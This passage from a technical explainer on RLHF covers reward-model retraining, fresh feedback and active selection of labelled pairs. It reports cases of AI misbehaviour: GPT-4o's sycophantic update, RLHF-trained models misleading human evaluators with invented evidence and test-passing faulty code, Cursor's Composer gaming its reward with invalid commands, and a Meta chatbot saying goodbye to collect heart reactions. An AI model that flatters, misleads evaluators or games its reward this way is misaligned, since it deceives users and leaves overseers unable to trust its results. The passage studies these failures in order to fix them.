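The first bracket is how much the reward model overrates the response. The last factor measures how easily training can change the response's score, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction, which lowers the scores of overrated responses and raises those of underrated ones. Suppose $\gamma$ times the last factor is 0.5. A response with a score of 8 and a true quality of 3 drops to 5.5. A response with a score and true quality of 6 stays at 6, so training now favors the second response.

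However, developers don't know $U$. One version of the method, relaxed FPO, queries the labeller about every candidate response. Another, lookahead FPO, uses the change in the reward model's predictions at its latest update. If the update lowered a response's score, its earlier score was probably too high. In the language-model experiment below, this estimate had the right sign for about 93% of candidates.

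That experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For each of 500 prompts, the policy wrote eight short responses and trained on the one with the highest score, with or without a correction. A frozen copy of the starting model acted as the labeller, and its preferences depended on the probability it assigned to each response. Qwen3.5-9B then compared the trained models' answers on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

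| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The 63.2% figure probably overstates the value of foresight. Relaxed FPO used the labeller's judgements of all eight candidates at every step, 4,000 in total, while ordinary training used 500 labels. The labeller was also the starting model itself, so the extra judgements may have kept the policy close to where it began, much as a KL penalty would. Lookahead FPO is the fairer test, and its win rate falls to 52.5% if ties count as half a win. Each method had only one training run. The comparisons also leave out the starting model, so they don't show whether ordinary training made the answers worse.

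The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point. Neural networks don't satisfy this assumption. In the small-network simulation, the loss curved downwards in at least one direction at all 81 points the team checked. The approximate correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as one calculated with the full curvature.

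A more basic objection is that the leader in this game maximizes the next reward model's score, not true quality. With accurate labels the two usually agree, because retraining lowers the scores of overrated responses. But a policy optimized for its full effect on retraining could also gain by producing responses that make the next reward model give higher scores in general. The approximate versions reduce this risk by counting mainly a response's effect on its own score. They don't protect against mistaken labellers, whose judgments would replace $U$.

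### Faults that both responses share

A labeller can only express an opinion about differences between the two responses. Suppose a reward model's score is $q(y)+b\,k(y)$, where $q$ is the quality of the answer, $k$ is 1 if the answer contains an irrelevant keyword and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is the points the reward model gives for that keyword. The Bradley–Terry formula depends on

$$q(y_w)-q(y_l)+b\,\big(k(y_w)-k(y_l)\big)$$

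If both answers contain the keyword, $b$ cancels out. The label then provides no information about whether people want the keyword.

This happened in the experiment by Hahm and colleagues with a model that they had trained to put the word "AI" into its better answers. Their first dataset had 5,120 pairs. In each later round, they took the best policy from the previous round, sampled four responses to each of 2,560 new prompts, and had GPT-4.1 rank them. By then nearly every response contained the keyword. The paper gives the shares of each kind of pair in the pooled data, from which the approximate numbers follow:

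| Which response contains the keyword | Pairs in round 1 | Pairs in round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the winner | 2,110 (41.2%) | 2,590 (16.9%) |
| Both | 160 (3.1%) | 9,910 (64.5%) |
| Neither | 2,840 (55.6%) | 2,850 (18.6%) |
| Only the loser | 6 (0.1%) | 6 (0.04%) |

Four rounds of fresh labelling added over 10,000 pairs, but almost none in which the response with the keyword was rejected. The number of pairs that favoured the keyword grew. The fifth round largely suppressed the use of the keyword, because uninformative pairs had by then diluted the misleading ones, but quality also improved more slowly.

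When the researchers showed GPT-4.1, the labeller, pairs of answers with similar content, it preferred the one without the keyword 79.4% of the time. This was the right preference, but the loop hardly ever produced the comparison that would have revealed it.

Comparing the policy's new responses with those of the starting model would not have solved this, because the starting model's answers without the keyword were mostly poor and answers with it would still have been preferred. The developer would need good answers without the keyword, perhaps from another model or from human editors, and would first have to suspect that the keyword was a problem. A political slant or a habit of recommending one brand may be harder to suspect. In separate tests, the team gave models such habits, which became more common when a reward model picked the best of up to 16 responses, without any further training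 of the policy.

Hahm and colleagues deliberately planted the link between the keyword and quality. Their result shows how a retraining loop affects such a link once it exists, but they leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training.

### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

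The ratings' contribution is uncertain because the update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the causes.

The checks before release are clearer evidence that fresh feedback can mislead. OpenAI gave the new model to a small group of users, and their ratings and behaviour suggested that they liked it. This feedback was fresh because the users were judging the model OpenAI was about to release. The offline tests generally looked good too, but none measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI put more weight on the users' response and completed the release on April 25. Two days later it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on April 28 it began to restore the old version.

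OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how an answer feels at the time. A user may approve of warm praise for a weak business plan and regret it six months later, but the later judgement never enters the data. Collecting ratings more often would not fix this, because users would still be rating answers before they saw the consequences.

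OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to block releases over behaviour problems, even when user trials look good. It also planned to add an optional early test phase and give hands-on testing more weight. These measures help catch a bad model after training. Its plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would change what the model learns from.

### Labellers who approve wrong answers

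Users' ratings are quick and casual, but paid evaluators who are trying to be accurate can also make systematic mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students. The readers had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, which they could consult. The students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. For each task, the team compared the evaluators' verdicts on answers to the same 250 questions from the model before and after RLHF.

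For the passages, the training reward came from either a reward model trained for that task or one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise, because the students in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
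|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Approval rose in every case, but the answers were barely more correct. The trained models defended wrong answers with invented or selective evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the students' tests and were harder to read. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in three minutes, so the readers had to rely heavily on the model's argument. When the model was trained with the task-specific reward, the readers were wrong more than half the time.

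The evidence that ordinary RLHF caused this is weak. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found major bugs in the code. In the passage task, the code cut the stories so short during training that 86 to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. A policy can still learn to sound right on those examples, even though it can't learn to answer them correctly. When they repeated the experiment with the general reward, using a newer Llama model and a few small fixes, the misleading behaviour disappeared. After they also corrected the bugs, training greatly improved accuracy.

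Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The evaluators also made real mistakes, whatever led the model to write those answers. The bugs suggest that the danger is greatest when a task is beyond the policy's ability, because persuasion may then be the only way left to earn a higher reward. The program task's reward copied the students' habits instead of being learned from their verdicts, so the task shows only what a policy can learn from a reward that checks no more than a hurried person would.

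Retraining can't correct mistakes that many labellers share. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer a persuasive wrong answer to a plain correct one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the best-fitting reward model scores the wrong answer $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx 0.41$ points higher. With 100,000 labels instead of 100, random slips average out and the estimate of this gap becomes more precise, but the gap itself doesn't shrink.

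Another option would be to filter out the misleading answers automatically. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. In earlier work, it had almost perfectly identified when a model was writing flawed code that researchers had deliberately trained it to write. On the answers from this study, it did no better than chance.

More careful judgements would help. The correct answers to the passage questions came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. A developer could buy only a small number of these more expensive labels, but could use them to check how often the cheaper labels are wrong and whether that rate rises from round to round.

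### Updating the reward model without new labels

Other repairs address only distribution shift. The staged training by Ackermann and colleagues reweights the old comparisons to suit the current policy, so it needs no new labels. But it depends on the old data containing pairs that show the policy's latest behavior, because reweighting can't add missing comparisons.

The weights are also hard to use because a handful of pairs could dominate training, as with importance sampling in DPO. The team's bound on the reward model's error grows in proportion to the largest weight. To limit the weights, they raise each one to the power 0.001. A pair that has become a million times as likely then counts at most 1.4% more than before.

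The correction is so mild that the weights may contribute little. On the summarization task, powers from 0.001 to 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.4% with no clear pattern, compared with 64.4% for PPO. This fits the earlier evidence that much of the method's gain comes from moving the anchor of the KL penalty.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, January 2026) presents a method that updates the reward model at every training step. The reward model takes as input both the response and the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers that the policy computes as it processes the text. To save time, the method trains only the final scoring layer and a small component that processes the hidden states, leaving the large language model inside the reward model unchanged.

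This method raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4% to 34.5%, with slightly shorter answers. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the AlpacaEval win rate to 25.4%, so the hidden states do seem to help. On Reddit summaries, a smaller policy's win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%.

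However, the labels for these updates come from the reward model. For each prompt, the response it scores highest becomes the winner and the one it scores lowest becomes the loser, and the update trains the model to widen the gap between their scores. If the model overrates a response, the update can make the error worse. A simpler version, which updated only the scoring layer and ignored the hidden states, cut the win rate on summaries from 75.3% to 66.9%, although it helped somewhat on AlpacaEval.

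The accuracy test doesn't show whether the full method avoids this danger, because it used UltraFeedback pairs, whose responses came from other models, and not what the policy wrote late in training. Huang and colleagues also report that their method gave higher rewards and let the policy move further from the reference model. Better benchmark results suggest that this movement was mostly useful, but the rewards and the distance would also increase if the policy were exploiting the reward model.

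## Getting more from each label: query selection and continuous updating

A developer can choose which pairs of responses to have labelled, as well as when to buy the labels. In active querying, the policy writes several responses to each prompt, and the developer picks the pair whose label should improve the reward model most. With continuous updating, the developer can use each small batch of labels to help choose the next pairs. In simulation, a team at Google DeepMind combined the two methods and needed about a tenth as many labels as offline training. Other experiments have had mixed results, and hundreds of small updates take a long time if each one has to wait for people to label the pairs.

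### Pairs on which reward models disagree

A single reward model's scores don't show how reliable they are. Developers can gauge reliability by training an ensemble, which is several reward models trained on the same labels from different random starting points, and comparing their scores. The models usually agree where the labels provide enough evidence to determine the score, and disagree elsewhere.

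Suppose an ensemble has four reward models, and each predicts the probability that a labeller will prefer the first response in a pair:

| Pair | Predictions | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A direct answer and an evasive one | 0.90, 0.92, 0.88, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.0002 |
| Two almost identical answers | 0.50, 0.52, 0.48, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0002 |
| A 600-word answer and a 200-word one | 0.90, 0.80, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.125 |

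The long and short answers are the most useful pair to label, because two of the four models have learned that longer is better and two have learned the opposite. If the developer trusts all four equally and the labeller picks the long answer, Bayes' rule raises the combined weight of the first two models from 50% to 85%. The same result for either of the other pairs would raise it only to 51%, because the models agree about those pairs. A label on the direct and evasive answers would probably confirm what all four predict, and all four give the almost identical answers even odds. In practice, developers retrain the models on the new label instead of reweighting them.

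Christiano and colleagues chose video clips this way in 2017, using the variance of an ensemble's predictions. They called the rule a crude approximation and found that it worsened performance in some tasks.

One weakness is that a label can reduce uncertainty without helping to find better responses. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) compared several selection rules using simulated labels, an ensemble of ten small networks and 100 candidate responses per prompt. Picking the most uncertain pair worked very well at first but later fell far behind a rule called double Thompson sampling. This rule picks a reward model at random and takes the response it scores highest, then repeats the process for the second response. Both responses then have some chance of being the best, so the developer doesn't pay for labels that only refine the scores of responses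 already known to be poor. The rule needed about a tenth as many labels to match the result of 30,000 labels on ordinary samples. However, the team never trained the policy and only used the finished reward model to pick the best of 100 responses.

### 20,000 labels in place of 200,000

Asghari and colleagues then applied active querying to a policy that learns as the labels arrive. They started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model after supervised fine-tuning and used 200,000 prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science, with another 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for the final test. The simulated labeller was the reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had been trained on real human feedback. It compared one pair of responses per prompt, and its labels arrived in batches of 64.

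The team compared four methods:

| Method | Model that writes the responses | Choice of pair | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Random | Once, after all the labels |
| Periodic | Latest policy | Random | Full retraining every 400 batches |
| Online | Current policy | Random, from 16 responses | Small adjustment after every batch |
| Information-directed | Current policy | Most disagreement, from 16 responses | Small adjustment after every batch |

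The information-directed method used a reward model with 100 extra heads. A head is a small network that turns the language model's internal representation of a response into a score. Each extra head adds together the outputs of two networks, one that learns from the labels and one with random parameters that never change. Where there are labels, the trained network can learn to compensate for the random one, so the heads give similar scores. Their scores differ more where there are no labels, because each head has a different random network. All the heads share one large language model, so together they increase the number of parameters by well under 5%.

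The 16 responses to a prompt $x$ form 120 possible pairs. The method sends the labeller the pair with the largest variance in predicted preference:

$$\arg\max_{y,\,y'}\ \mathrm{Var}_Z\big[\,p_\phi(y\succ y'\mid x,Z)\,\big]$$

where $Z$ is the number of the head, from 1 to 100. In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment about water-rich foods was positive or negative. The pair with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", where a label would be worthless. The pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral".

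After each batch, the method adjusts the reward model and then the policy. When it compares response $y$ with response $y'$, it changes the probability of $y$ with a strength of

$$p_\phi(y\succ y'\mid x)-\tfrac12+\epsilon$$

A positive value makes $y$ more likely and a negative value makes it less likely. The small positive constant $\epsilon$, which the team calls an affirmative nudge, prevents the policy from collapsing during online training. Without it, the policy improved for a while and then collapsed. A lower learning rate delayed the collapse, and going back to an earlier version of the policy avoided it, but both gave worse results than the nudge.

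Suppose the reward model gives $y$ an 80% chance of winning. Without the nudge, the strengths are +0.30 for $y$ and −0.30 for $y'$. With an invented nudge of 0.05, they become +0.35 and −0.25. The nudge may work for the same reason as the imitation term that some researchers add to DPO, since it adds a slight pull towards responses that the policy has actually written. (A constant would have no average effect on purely random samples, but most of the training pairs combine high-scoring and low-scoring responses from the 16.)

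With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed method matched the win rate of offline training with 200,000 labels. The periodic and online methods also did much better than offline training, so frequent updating accounts for part of the gain and the choice of pairs for the rest. The more complex heads probably don't explain the gain, because a similar head did not improve the other methods. The team also tried updating the policy directly from the labels, without a reward model, but the results were not competitive.

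The method uses more computation to reduce the number of labels it needs. For each batch of 64 labels, the policy generates 16 responses to each of 128 prompts, or 2,048 in total. At that rate, 20,000 labels require about 640,000 responses.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the simulator both supplied the labels and graded the final policies, and no people took part. A method that learns the simulator's preferences ten times faster will also learn its mistakes faster, which will raise the win rate. The KL penalty measures drift from a moving average of the policy's own recent parameters, so it doesn't keep the policy near the starting model, which could be risky with a less reliable judge. Other groups can't easily check the result because the report deliberately leaves out some details needed to reproduce it.

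### The projected thousandfold gain

The report also projects that a million labels with the new method would be as good as a billion with offline training. This figure is an extrapolation. The team fitted the same type of curve to the win rates of each method:

$$w(n)=1-0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

Here $n$ is the number of labels, $a$ is the number at which the curve gives a win rate of 50%, and $b$ determines how quickly the remaining losses disappear.

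The two curves have different values of $b$, so the projected gain keeps growing with $n$. For it to rise from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, $b$ must be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline training. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230, so a modest error in the fit changes the projection a great deal. A billion labels is also 5,000 times the number of training prompts in the experiment.

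The formula also assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison. In the group's 2024 experiments, win rates appeared to level off, which the researchers attributed to the reward model's limited capacity. Overoptimization could also make a win rate fall. The tenfold saving is the safer figure to plan with because it was measured, though only in simulation.

### Other tests of query selection

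In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared selection rules using responses from 30 open-weight models, with an AI judge as the labeller. They used each resulting dataset to train a reward model and, separately, an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO. The table shows gains over the starting model, in points, for three of the rules. The policy's gain is averaged over four benchmarks, and the reward model's is measured on RewardBench 2.

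| Pair sent to the judge | Policy trained with DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Training on the most uncertain pairs worked worse than training on random ones for DPO. For the reward model it worked 1.9 points better, just under the 2 points that the team considers significant. Pairs with a large predicted difference in quality worked best for both DPO and the reward model. Labeling 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs gave a better policy than labeling 60,000 random pairs, probably because a clear winner gives DPO a less noisy signal than two similar answers do.

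This result is compatible with the one from Google DeepMind, where the uncertain pairs were used mainly to train the reward model. The policy in that work trained mostly on pairs that the reward model had scored far apart. A developer who uses DPO without a reward model shouldn't expect the same benefit from labelling uncertain pairs.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found little benefit from active querying in online DPO. The experiments used models of up to 7 billion parameters with several reward models and AI judges. The selection rule chose the prompts on which the policy's responses were most varied, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. It gave no consistent improvement in win rate over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. Active selection did help when training was fragile. With one 2-billion-parameter model, random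 selection cut the average score on general benchmarks by about 10 to 12 points under two of the judges, with large differences between runs, while active selection left the score almost unchanged. The paper suggests that responses from the current policy are already so informative that random selection is hard to improve on. It tested only one selection rule, which did not use an ensemble.

Only one test here used labels from real people, and it involved simulated control tasks rather than language. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports that with crowdworkers' labels, none of the methods did better with active selection than with random selection. The paper suggests that the crowdworkers' preferences may have fallen into several distinct groups, which the reward models couldn't represent. Active querying might then make matters worse,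 because reward models may keep disagreeing about pairs on which people disagree, however many labels the developer buys.

Instead of selecting among the policy's responses, a developer can train it to write more informative ones, as XPO does with its exploration term. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes that term larger for pairs unlike those already labelled. The method measures this difference with much the same uncertainty formula that Xiong and colleagues used, but applies it to the language model's internal representations. After three rounds with simulated labels, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a win rate of 41.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 36.1% for online DPO and 38.2% for XPO. On held-out prompts like those used in training, the lead over online DPO was only 1.6 points. When program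 tests supplied the labels, a coding model improved by 4.9 points more than with online DPO on easy problems and 1.0 more on hard ones. The gains are modest, but the method needs only three rounds of labelling, so it avoids most of the delay that continuous updating causes.

### How long 313 updates take

At 64 labels per update, 20,000 labels require about 313 updates. In a simulation, the labels for each batch arrive almost at once. With people, the developer has to put the new policy online, collect the labels, check them and update both models before the next batch can start. The time for one such cycle largely determines the length of the project:

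| Labels per update | Total labels | Updates | Time per cycle | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 20,000 | 313 | 5 minutes | 26 hours |
| 64 | 20,000 | 313 | 1 hour | 13 days |
| 64 | 20,000 | 313 | 1 day | 10 months |
| 25,600 | 200,000 | 8 | 3 weeks | 24 weeks |

The last row shows periodic retraining every 400 batches, assuming that labellers complete 12,500 comparisons a week, as in the earlier cost example, and that each round of training takes a week. Even with ten times as many labels, this schedule would finish sooner than continuous updating with a one-day cycle. But at $1.50 per label, the 200,000 labels for periodic retraining would cost $300,000, while the 20,000 for continuous updating would cost $30,000.

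The one-hour cycle is demanding too. If each comparison takes five minutes, a batch of 64 requires more than five hours of work, so the developer needs at least six people labelling around the clock for two weeks. If they work only eight hours a day, the project takes about eight weeks. The cycle also leaves little time to check their work, which was already a problem in OpenAI's 2019 experiments.

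Larger batches are a compromise. With 640 labels per update, 20,000 labels need only 32 updates, or about a month at one a day. Asghari and colleagues report no results between updating every 64 labels and retraining every 25,600, so it isn't clear how much of the saving would remain at 640.

### Products that learn from their users

A product with many users can provide fresh feedback much faster than a labelling company. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Tab model on whether programmers accept the code the model suggests. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that the model handles over 400 million requests a day, and that releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

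The users' reactions serve directly as the reward, so this method doesn't need a reward model. In a simplified example from Cursor, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the probability of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25$$

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether it leads to further ones.

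The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since $0.79\times1.28\approx1.01$, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before but saw fewer unwanted ones.

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands as an agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor uses billions of tokens from user interactions, because the signal is noisy, and tests the new version before release. In comparisons with live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and delays fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, reported without margins of error.

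Composer also learned to exploit the reward. The training system discarded examples with invalid commands, so the model began to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Engineers noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

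Cursor argues that real users make this kind of cheating easier to detect, because they complain when the model stops being useful. This works for faults that users notice quickly, but less well when the signal itself rewards the wrong thing. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that it originally trained its Copilot coding assistant to maximize the acceptance rate, then realized that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how much of the accepted code programmers keep.

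Chatbots have no equivalent of code that stays in a project, so their developers rely on weaker signals. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a Meta chatbot partly on the heart emoji that users attach to about 0.1% of its messages. They fitted a reward model to past reactions and combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, then tested two strengths of the new signal on live users:

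| Weight on heart reactions | Change in reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often send a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye. At the higher weight, it sometimes did so in every message. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The reward model had predicted users' reactions well, and its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual reaction rates of ten earlier models. But as with the ratings behind ChatGPT's sycophantic update, getting more reactions did not mean the model was more helpful.

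Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger show both the gains and the risks of repeated updates. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of the model, eight of them released to the public between August 2024 and April 2025. Meta tested each released version on randomly chosen users for seven days, and seven of the eight increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in how many people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them.

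The failure was the twelfth generation, which users engaged with 2.9% less deeply. The reward model had scored its responses above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on conversations from users, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations from internal testers. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had overoptimized against the reward model, even though the team refreshed its data every round. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning sign. They also take their main reward from trained annotators, because they found users' behaviour too noisy. Even when the method works, engagement measures how much people use a product, which may not be what is good for them.

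Few developers can train this way. A small change in a rare signal is hard to detect without enormous traffic. Han and colleagues gave each version of their model a million prompts, which produced only about 1,000 heart reactions for the original version, and the 9.7% increase was barely distinguishable from chance. The developer also needs the right to use customers' data, the engineering to release new versions safely, and a product in which a bad answer does little harm.

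The feedback must also arrive quickly. Users currently react within about an hour of Composer suggesting an edit. Cursor expects agents to take on longer tasks and to get user feedback only every few hours or less often. Each reaction would then be more informative, because the user would be judging a finished piece of work, but it would take longer to reach the policy.
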